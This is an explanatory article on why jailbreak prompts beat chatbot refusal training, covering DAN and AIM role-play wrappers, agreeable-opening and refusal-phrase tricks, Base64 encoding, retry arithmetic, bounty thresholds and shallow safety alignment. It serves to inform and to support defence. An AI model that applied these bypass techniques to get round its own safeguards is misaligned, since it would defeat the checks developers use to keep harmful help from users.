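# Why One Known Jailbreak Can Work Against a Popular Chatbot, and How Developers Respond

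## What a jailbreak is and how a chatbot learns to refuse

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI chatbot so that it gives help its developer trained or set it to refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to decline some requests, such as those for working ransomware or the steps to make a nerve agent. A jailbreak gets the answer through the prompt alone, without breaking into a computer or changing the model. People began to share such prompts soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. After more than three years of countermeasures, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) still called it "probably impossible" to make any model fully immune.

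A single known jailbreak prompt can keep working for many users and many different requests, and sometimes on competing companies' models. How a chatbot learns to refuse requests explains much of this.

### How refusal gets into a model

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different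 replies.

Nothing in pretraining favours refusal. A model that predicts chemistry textbooks well has absorbed a good deal of chemistry, the dangerous parts included. Refusal comes from safety training, which follows pretraining, and in its simplest form this is more imitation. The developer collects prompts together with good replies and trains the model to reproduce the replies. For a prompt x and a target reply y, the training objective in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) comes down to minimising

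−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The more probable the model makes the target reply, the smaller the sum. To teach refusal, the developer adds some harmful prompts whose target reply is a refusal. The formula stays as it was. It has no term for harm, and it treats a refusal exactly as it treats a recipe for soup.

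A chatbot needs few such examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, which draws on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, making refusals about 5% of the training data is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. Roughly one toxic prompt in twenty still gets an unsafe reply, even when nobody has tried to disguise the request.

Commercial developers go further. *RISA* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The company first trained the model on human demonstrations, then built a reward model (a second model that learns which replies people prefer), and then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give replies that the reward model scores highly. In one later variant, the model criticises and rewrites its own replies, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. Another, Safe RLHF, collects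 separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and maximises helpfulness within a limit on harm. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), helps them follow the company's written policies and resist attempts to get round them.

All of these methods change the model's weights, and so change the probabilities of its possible responses. After safety training, a refusal is the likely continuation of a request that resembles the harmful examples, but the model contains no code that checks requests against a list and returns a refusal. The likelihood of a refusal depends on the wording, the language and everything earlier in the conversation.

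The errors models make are consistent with refusal being a learned behaviour. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) point out that safety training often leads models to refuse harmless requests too. They argue that reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a chain of reasoning can be a "rubber stamp" for a predetermined reply. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three small open models. They found that the method, and not just the data, changed how a model computes a refusal internally, which would not happen if refusal were a rule in code. None of the methods achieved all three of their goals: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. Large commercial models may differ.

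Refusal training leaves most of the dangerous knowledge in the model. A jailbreak therefore only has to supply a context in which the answer is a more likely continuation than the refusal, and many contexts can do this. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog in 2024, spoke of "a million and one ways" to ask a refused question again.

### What stands between a user and an answer

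The developer of a commercial chatbot places a system prompt before the conversation, with standing instructions on matters such as tone, tools and forbidden topics. The model learns in training to give these instructions more weight than the user's messages, but it receives both as text.

The user's message may then go through an input filter, or classifier, which is a separate model that reads the conversation and decides whether to block it. If the message passes, the chatbot's model writes a reply, and an output filter can check the reply as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which the output classifier scores the text at every token and stops the reply once the score crosses a threshold. OpenAI describes comparable checks for its GPT-Live voice models, which can steer or interrupt a spoken answer.

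Account monitoring works over a longer period. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse what users write and do, and says the company revokes access when it detects people planning violence. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can also refuse more readily once OpenAI has flagged a user as potentially high-risk.

To get one harmful answer, a jailbreak has to overcome the model's refusal and get past any input and output filters that cover the subject. The system prompt adds little separate protection because it works only through the model's tendency to obey it. Monitoring often acts too late to stop a first answer, but it can stop a long project. The filters do not cover every subject equally. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Where no filter covers a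 subject, the model's refusal may be the only obstacle.

An attacker's options also depend on how they reach the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI, treats the system prompt and the message history as places where an attack can enter. Someone who uses a model through an API, the connection that companies offer to programmers, can often write the system prompt and make up earlier turns of the conversation, which a visitor to the website normally cannot do.

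Because a chatbot can have several layers of defense, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. OpenAI defines jailbreaks as prompts that circumvent the model's refusal training, and it runs its published jailbreak tests on the model without the production classifiers. Anthropic took a narrower view in June 2026, when a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced a success against its new model, Claude Fable 5. As SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that getting a model to continue past its conversational refusals is a longstanding weakness of nearly all such models and doesn't affect the separate classifiers. It added that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that reading, but the distinction is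 fair, and Pliny may well have gotten past the model's refusals without defeating the classifiers.

Developers call this layering "defence in depth". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as increasingly common, but adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### Prompt injection and altered weights

People often call prompt injection a jailbreak too. Most security writers now use "prompt injection" to mean an attack that usually comes from a third party, who plants instructions in a web page, email or document. A chatbot that reads the text for a user then follows those instructions. The user is the victim in this case, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

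Sources use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently, however. OpenAI calls planted instructions "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classified jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection. Willison (2024) objected to such usage in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. The techniques overlap, since a planted instruction may need a jailbreak to take effect, but the success rate of one attack is weak evidence of the other's.

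The second attack alters the model itself, so it needs no clever prompt. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A person with the weights can train the model to stop refusing or interfere with its computation. They can also run it on their own machine without a company's filters, and the developer can't patch that copy later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "fundamental limitations" on safeguarding such models. By contrast, the developer of a hosted chatbot keeps the weights, sees the traffic and can change the system quickly, so it can respond to a jailbreak.

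### Four things that "works" can mean

A reusable jailbreak is a fixed wrapper with a slot for the request, so the user changes only the request. The wrapper might set up a role, claim some authority, or put the text into an unusual format. Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, which can combine into more than a hundred million valid wrappers, and used each wrapper they chose unchanged on many requests.

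Saying that such a wrapper "works" can mean several things. It may be reliable, succeeding nearly every time someone repeats the same request. It may be universal, succeeding for most of the different requests placed inside it. It may transfer, succeeding on a model other than the one it was found on. And it may persist, still succeeding weeks or months later. None of these guarantees the others. A wrapper could get the same single answer every time and fail on every other request, or it could get answers on a whole subject, but only from one company's model and only until the next update.

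Developers pay the most attention to universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as prompting approaches that reliably bypass safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draw out detailed, specific information. They worry about a non-expert attempting something with many steps, who needs help at most of them and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that unlocks only one answer would not help such a person much. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic expected anyone using a model to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks if not months.

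A test needs a set number of questions, though, and that number varies. Sharma and colleagues write of "most target queries" in their abstract, but their bounty contest paid for universal jailbreaks against a list of ten questions. A follow-up by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used eight. OpenAI has also run contests, including its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

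| Test | Requests | What counts as universal |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 10 | Answers to all ten, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 8 | Answers to all eight, with at least half the detail; more than five of eight counts as a "high-risk vulnerability" |
| Timm and colleagues | 72 in each of five domains | Real help on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain |
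| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 10 | One prompt that answers all ten from a clean chat |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 5 | One prompt that answers all five from a clean chat without prompting moderation |

These thresholds differ widely in how hard they are to meet. FAR.AI would count a wrapper as universal if it obtained real help on 80% of the requests in one domain. If that wrapper had an independent 80% chance of success on each question, it would clear all five of OpenAI's questions in a single run about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and all the questions in a run of ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A company can therefore report in good faith that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, while an outside tester with a lower threshold would count several. Some statements give no number. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak as a method that can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards".

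When the Anthropic study came out in February 2025, Willison criticised its all-or-nothing target, arguing that a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. The strict target is defensible for a weapons programme with dozens of steps, but much less so when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

Timm and colleagues took many of their jailbreak components from public sources but rewrote most of them, because they expected companies to have patched the exact prompts in wide circulation. In their experience, the underlying mechanism still works when the prompt is reworded, so a famous prompt can stop working within days while a close variant works for years. OpenAI guards against the return of old attacks by regression testing, which means running jailbreaks from earlier test periods against each new model.

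The severity scale that Anthropic proposed in July 2026 divides jailbreaks' properties differently, along four axes. The first, breadth, is the same as universality. The second, ease of weaponization, includes reliability, since a technique that needs many retries scores low. The third, capability gain, measures how far the unlocked help goes beyond existing tools, and the fourth is discoverability. The scale has no separate axis for transfer or persistence, but assessors can account for persistence by raising the score at their discretion when no quick fix exists.

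### The arithmetic of trying again

Reliability matters less than one might expect, because a user can simply try again. Suppose a wrapper succeeds on a certain request with probability p at each try, and suppose the tries are independent. All of k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 20, this comes to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A model that refuses nine times in ten therefore looks fairly safe in a single test, but will probably fail if someone spends half an hour retrying. Cutting p to 0.01 lowers the chance over 20 tries to 18%, but a short program can send the roughly 210 tries needed to bring it back to 88%. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in some of its own tests, where a model facing n attacks passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one.

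Real tries are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. One reason is that requests differ. An average success rate of 10% could mean that every request has a one in ten chance on each try. It could also mean that one request in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do. In that case, twenty tries at a request achieve no more than one, and the chance of success is 10%, not 88%. Smaller differences between requests also lower the chance, but by less. The company may also detect twenty near-identical attempts from one account, since monitoring is designed to catch such patterns, and may tighten the model's refusals for that user or close the account.

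However, few attackers send the same text twenty times. They look at the refusal and change something, so later tries can have better odds than earlier ones. To benefit from retrying, though, a user must be able to recognise a success. A refusal is obvious, but a wrong quantity in a confidently worded answer is not, and missing it could be decisive for the non-expert whom Sharma and colleagues have in mind.

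Measuring success over repeated attempts avoids some of this guesswork. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra against indirect prompt injection, a different attack whose chance of success also grows with repeated attempts. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, those figures would correspond to success rates of about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, so either model would look close to perfect in a test that allowed only one attempt.

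### One model, many users

The same calculation applies to attempts by many people. If each attempt to devise a new wrapper has a one in ten thousand chance of success, ten thousand independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one that works. A popular chatbot attracts far more people with the time and curiosity to try than an obscure one does.

A jailbreak that works for one user can work for many others, because users of a hosted chatbot generally reach copies of the same model, with the same weights and similar filters. Once someone has done the work of finding the wrapper, others need only copy and paste it. Timm and colleagues describe a public trade in such methods across published papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers. On Anthropic's severity scale, a technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, regardless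 of the skill it took to find.

Giving every user the same model also helps the defender. A patch to a hosted model protects all users' conversations at once, and the developer will probably see any prompt that circulates widely. The advantage goes to whoever learns of a jailbreak first, so companies pay to find out before attackers do. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on its biology questions to $50,000 and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

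## 2022–2023: shared prompts and the first explanation of why they work

A few weeks after ChatGPT's release, its users began to trade ways around its refusals. The best known started in December 2022 as a Reddit post by a 22-year-old college student who gave reporters only the name Walker. He had asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who had no rules to follow. In that role, ChatGPT offered opinions on Hitler and speculated about who killed John F. Kennedy, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). Walker told Business Insider that he got the idea from a Reddit forum that was already full of "evil" versions of ChatGPT.

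DAN was a reusable wrapper, since the description of the character stayed the same whatever the user went on to ask.

### DAN and its successors

Within days, some users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even as DAN. They reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, which appeared on February 4, 2023, added a game with a penalty for every refusal. Vice reported that DAN 6.0 and a simplified variant followed on February 7, by which time OpenAI seemed to have added new filters. DAN 5.0's creator wrote that it "may have been nerfed, possibly directly by OpenAI", in a post quoted in Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT*.

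Nobody outside OpenAI could be sure why a DAN prompt had stopped working. The company declined to comment on DAN, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said only that it now updated ChatGPT's model every week. A prompt can fail because a chatbot's replies vary by chance, or because of an update made for an unrelated reason. Researchers got better evidence by putting the same questions to versions of the models from different dates.

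One of the prompts they used was AIM, another role-play wrapper. It had the most votes on Jailbreak Chat, a website the student Alex Albert had set up in early 2023 where people could post and rate jailbreaks (Metz, *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, 2023). For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put 100 sensitive questions inside AIM and sent them to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% and then 96%. GPT-4 also answered fewer of the questions when they were sent without AIM, 21% in March and 5% in June, so the change may not have been a patch aimed at AIM.

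*JailbreakRadar* (2024), which repeated a set of attacks every two weeks, later found the opposite pattern. Nearly all of the attacks weakened on GPT-3.5 as OpenAI updated it, while results on GPT-4 were more stable.

The DAN series had a similar record. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) tested several versions, trying each one five times on each of 40 questions. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. Each total includes 50 successes from two of the study's eight subject areas, political campaigning and government decisions, where OpenAI's models refused nothing. DAN 5.0 succeeded in only 43 of the other 150 attempts, or 29%. The study suggests that OpenAI had noticed the older versions and begun to block them. If so, the figures reflect how long the company had known about a prompt as well as how good the prompt was.

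An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but would warn, suspend or even ban users who kept breaking its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called "democratized red teaming" one reason for releasing the models, and said the company was considering a bounty programme. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, expected "sort of a race", in which some jailbreaks would stop working and people would find new ones.

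### The prompts in circulation

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest survey of shared jailbreak prompts from this period. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts, dated December 2022 to December 2023, from 14 sources across Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, and the researchers checked a random sample of 400 prompts by hand to verify the labels.

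At least 803 accounts had shared a jailbreak. Nearly four in five had done so only once, which suggests they were amateurs, and commenters often argued about whether the prompts worked. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest refined 36 prompts over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues then grouped the prompts by similar wording and found 131 families. More than 90% of these contained fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The larger families lasted 208 days, probably because people copy and vary a prompt once they see that it works. Most families first appeared on Reddit or Discord and reached websites about three weeks later. One stayed on Discord for more than three months, where users had explicitly asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection, evidently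 by OpenAI.

To measure how well the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the eleven largest families and combined them with 390 questions, 30 in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted. They tested each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples, and counted an attempt as successful only if the reply answered the question. OpenAI and Google have long since replaced the commercial models in the table, so the success rates are historical.

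| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44% | 69% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 53% | 56% | 91% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 60% | 68% | 97% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 48% | 66% | 95% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 86% | 87% | 94% |

The first column shows why the averages need careful reading. The 13 areas included political lobbying, where GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak could add little. Questions about illegal activity are a fairer test because GPT-3.5 answered only 5% of them without a jailbreak. It answered 52% on average with a jailbreak, and all of them with the most effective one.

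People had written these prompts mainly for ChatGPT, but the best ones worked nearly as well on models from other developers. Explanations for this came later, from research on the models' internals. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. We can't conclude that it worked for that whole time, because the main tests used versions of the two models from March 2023.

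A smaller experiment better shows how long jailbreaks keep working. Shen and colleagues ran 55 of the most widely copied jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 69% on the March version and 67% on the June version, but OpenAI's November version cut it to 10%. The best prompt's success rate fell from 99.8% to 48%.

The November version answered questions without a wrapper about as often as before, so OpenAI hadn't made the model stricter in general. But it refused to add one and one when the researchers put that request inside one of the blocked wrappers. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard triggered mainly by the wrapper rather than the request.

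A safeguard of that kind works only if it can recognize the different forms the wrapper can take. Random typing errors in 5% of the words brought the best prompt's success rate back up to 78%, and errors in 10% of the words brought it to 86%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat a prompt's original rate. Three prompts from smaller, less famous families worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording. The separate filters available at the time didn't help much either. The best of three, OpenAI's own moderation tool, cut the most effective prompt's success rate by 43 percentage points but the average rate by only 9.

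### What untrained people could do

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, studied who could write jailbreak prompts. They recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, all of whom had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten, and the researchers called them novices. The participants all had to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They had unlimited tries and saw no examples of jailbreaks beforehand.

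Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly, and ChatGPT refused every time. About half the novices then made a small change, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but this failed too. Some had more success with an excuse, presenting the fake story as a way of keeping people safe. The researchers had not seen this pattern in the public prompts, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer. The self-described experts did better overall, and some novices never got past a refusal. But the novices' ideas were more varied than those of the experts, who mostly imitated jailbreaks they already knew.

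This is decent evidence that an ordinary person could devise a jailbreak in 2023, but only for one fairly easy task. Misinformation was among the subjects on which the models were easiest to jailbreak, and writing or checking a fake news story takes no technical knowledge. The study doesn't show whether the same people could have gotten usable instructions for something dangerous.

Half of the participants were allowed to use ChatGPT itself to write their prompts, which made no statistically significant difference. The researchers also built a fully automated program in which one model rewrote a failed prompt and another scored the result, for up to 100 rounds. It turned 729 of the participants' 766 failed attempts into successes.

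Yu and colleagues also tested 448 public jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Average success rates for the different types of jailbreak ranged from 20% to 29%, even though the team counted any reply short of a refusal as a success. Shen and colleagues had measured a much higher rate, 69%, on the OpenAI models. The two studies used different questions and dates, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of prompts, since Shen's team drew theirs from the most-copied families. A typical jailbreak from the internet usually failed, but Yu's team found four that succeeded more than half the time on average across all three models and every type of request.

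The researchers changed and removed parts of AIM, the most effective of the four prompts, to see what made it work. Changing the name of the chatbot's character made little difference. Removing the sentences that described the character as amoral, or the ones that forbade it to refuse, cut the success rate almost in half. The story seems to have mattered less than the instructions that came with it.

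### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the first systematic explanation of why such instructions can outweigh a model's training. It proposed that safety training fails in two ways and traced both to how developers build the models.

The first explanation was competing objectives. Developers train a commercial chatbot to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible. A jailbreak can make them conflict, so that the chatbot can refuse only by disobeying an instruction or writing something very unlike ordinary text.

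Some wrappers, for example, tell the model to open its reply agreeably. This instruction is harmless on its own, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the opening. It then has to continue, one token at a time, from text that already expresses agreement. In the text a model learns from, people who have just agreed to something rarely refuse it in the next sentence, so a refusal is now unlikely. Other wrappers set style rules that happen to exclude the usual phrases of a refusal. Without those phrases, the model is more likely to begin an answer, and once it has begun, it tends to continue.

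The conflict is visible in the training objective itself. In simplified form, the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used for InstructGPT maximises

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + γ log π(z)

Here r is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy of it from before this stage, and z is a piece of ordinary pretraining text. The second term penalises the model for moving away from π₀, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Without these terms, the model may lose general ability. But they also mean that even safety training balances the reward for a refusal against keeping the model's earlier behaviour.

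A little algebra shows how a prompt can exploit this. Leave out the last term, and suppose that every harmful answer scores r_A and every refusal scores r_R. The model that maximises what remains has

π(answer) / π(refusal) = [π₀(answer) / π₀(refusal)] × exp[(r_A − r_R) / β]

The first factor comes from the earlier model and the second from safety training. Suppose the earlier model was equally likely to answer or refuse a certain request, and safety training multiplies the odds of an answer by 1/1,000. The finished model then answers about once in a thousand tries. If a wrapper would have made the earlier model 10,000 times more likely to answer than to refuse, and the second factor stays the same, the odds become ten to one in favour of an answer. This is how a model can be thoroughly trained to refuse a request and still answer it when a wrapper is added. The numbers are only an illustration,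 because real training never reaches this optimum and a reward model may well score a wrapped request differently from a bare one.

### Mismatched generalization

The second cause is that pretraining covers an enormous variety of text, while safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples. A model therefore understands harmful requests in many forms that nobody has taught it to refuse.

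The main example in Wei and colleagues is Base64, a standard way to write data as letters and digits. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 had learned it well enough in pretraining to read and follow requests written in it, but their safety training probably included no such requests. The models responded to some encoded requests that they would have refused in plain English. Ciphers, deliberate misspellings, rarer languages and unusual output formats can work for the same reason. In these cases, the second factor in the formula above is close to 1, because training has not made the model more likely to refuse such input.

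### Why one wrapper serves many requests

Both causes apply whatever the user asks about. An instruction about how a reply should begin makes the model more likely to answer whether the question concerns fraud or explosives, and any text can be encoded. The user can therefore change the request and keep the rest of the prompt, which is why a single prompt could spread across forums and serve thousands of people with different aims.

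A wrapper's success still depends somewhat on the request. If a wrapper multiplies the odds of an answer by a fixed amount, it will succeed only where safety training has lowered those odds by less than that. It should then work on most subjects but do worst on those the developer cares about most. The results in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* are consistent with this. The same 78 prompts succeeded on GPT-4 in 76% of attempts for fraud and deception, but in only 45% for content such as harassment and incitement to self-harm.

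The formula also suggests why combining devices works so well. If two devices each multiply the odds by 100 and act independently, together they multiply the odds by 10,000. The pair could therefore succeed easily on a request where either device alone would fail.

### The experiment

Wei and colleagues tested their two ideas by using them to design jailbreaks. They compared 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The methods included several popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat and a control that sent the request unchanged. The first set had 32 requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, so the companies had already had a chance to train against them. The researchers read every reply and marked it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of on-topic answers.

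| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Rules against refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| AIM | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

Two controls tested the competing-objectives explanation. When the prompt asked for a neutral greeting instead of the agreeable opening, the number of successful requests on GPT-4 fell from seven to two. When the researchers reversed the rules about refusal phrases, it fell from eight to zero. The samples are small, but prompts of nearly the same shape and length lost most of their effect, as the explanation predicts.

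Combining techniques worked on some requests where each technique had failed on its own. On Claude v1.3, a wrapper that joined three simple techniques worked on 21 of the 32 requests. Separately, the three had worked on zero, five and twelve requests, or at most 17 in total, so at least four of the 21 succeeded only when the techniques were combined.

To check that they hadn't tuned their prompts to the 32 requests, the researchers tested the best three methods on 317 new ones. They had not looked at these beforehand, and both GPT-4 and Claude refused them when asked plainly. The strongest combination got GPT-4 to answer 93% of the new requests and Claude to answer 87%. At least one of the three methods worked on 96% of them with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

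Claude's results on role play show what a targeted patch could do. Anthropic had apparently trained the model against harmful role play, and AIM, which worked so well on GPT-4, got nothing from it. The training had side effects, since Claude also refused a harmless request when it came inside one of these role-play wrappers. And it left other routes open. Every one of the 32 requests still fell to some method. (Developers later trained against much broader sets of attacks.)

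The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success and didn't score its accuracy or detail, so the rates are not comparable with those from later contests that require half the detail an unrestricted model would give. They also couldn't see inside the models or their training data, and *Jailbroken* describes its confirmation of the two causes as indirect. That seems right. The two causes capture something real, since they help people invent jailbreaks, but other causes could also be at work. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and said that the reasons for such failures remained insufficiently understood. It tried to refine the explanation by examining which domains of language each stage of training had covered.

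### Would larger models solve the problem?

Wei and colleagues thought that making models larger would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what training optimises, so a larger model with the same objective has the same conflict. Mismatched generalization might even get worse, because a larger model learns to read more kinds of input and safety training has to cover all of them.

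One direct comparison supported this. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand Base64, so 91% of its replies to encoded requests were unclear and only 3% were harmful answers. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and 34% of its replies were harmful answers. But AIM worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4. The more capable model resisted the popular role-play prompts better, but its ability to read Base64 made it vulnerable to an attack that rarely worked on its predecessor.

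Anthropic's own statements and the FAR.AI tests show that jailbreaks still work on models in 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4 was. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports support for mismatched generalization, using compound attacks that combine techniques models can resist individually. But this evidence doesn't test the claim about scale alone, because companies also changed their safety training and added filters while they enlarged their models. Nobody can say how a much larger GPT-4 with the safety training of 2023 would have behaved.

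The argument underrated the possibility that a more capable model may be better at recognising a harmful request in disguise. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* had already suggested that GPT-4 might resist better than GPT-3.5 because it understood more of what it was writing, and OpenAI now says that reasoning before answering helps its models resist jailbreaks. Greater capability seems to help both attackers and defenders. The prediction that scale alone will not fix the problem looks sound so far, but there is much less support for the stronger suggestion that scale tends to widen the gap.

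*Jailbroken* suggested that a full solution might have to incorporate human values from pretraining onwards, rather than add them to a finished model. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face similarly told Vice in February 2023 that after-the-fact safety measures were "inherently limited", but also that controlling the training data was much more laborious and expensive.

Wei and colleagues' other proposal was safety-capability parity, meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64 will let through an encoded request for a weapon that the chatbot can decode. As models learn subtler ways of reading and writing, a weaker filter would miss more such requests.

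This argument is persuasive for filters that must understand a message to judge it, but less so as a general rule. A simple filter could block whatever it cannot read, though it would also refuse some harmless messages, and an output filter may catch a plain-language answer to a question it never understood. Later designs also include probes, which read the chatbot's internal activations and so can use some of its understanding of the message. The safeguard that OpenAI apparently added to GPT-3.5 in November 2023 was almost certainly less sophisticated than the model, since it blocked a simple sum, yet it stopped most of that year's famous jailbreaks. It became much less effective against the best of them when a few words were misspelled, although the model could still read those words easily.

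## 2024–2025: why refusals give way, seen from inside the model

Wei and colleagues had to infer their two causes by comparing prompts with replies. Developers of open models publish the weights, so researchers can compare a model before and after safety training and read the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Such studies found two weak points: the first few words of a reply, and an internal signal that refusal largely depends on. They also help explain why a prompt written for one company's model can work on another's.

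### The first few tokens

Most refusals begin the same way. For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two small open models 330 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

These openings strongly influence whether the rest of the reply is a refusal. The researchers also tested the base versions of both models, which had not yet been safety-trained and gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama-2) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests. When the researchers started the reply with a short refusal phrase and let the model continue, the most effective phrase cut those rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that a reply that starts with a refusal usually continues as one.

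Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. It can make a refusing opening very likely and leave the rest of the model's behaviour almost as it was. To find out whether real training had done this, the team took a set of harmful answers and measured, at each position, how far the safety-trained model's predictions differed from the base model's. For a request x and an answer y, the difference at position k is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

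Dₖ = Σᵥ π_trained(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × log [π_trained(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / π_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the base model gives the refusal token a probability of 10% and the trained model gives it 99%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities are 50% and 52%, it is less than 0.001.

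In both Llama-2 and Gemma, the trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues called this "shallow safety alignment".

The probability of a complete harmful answer h is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

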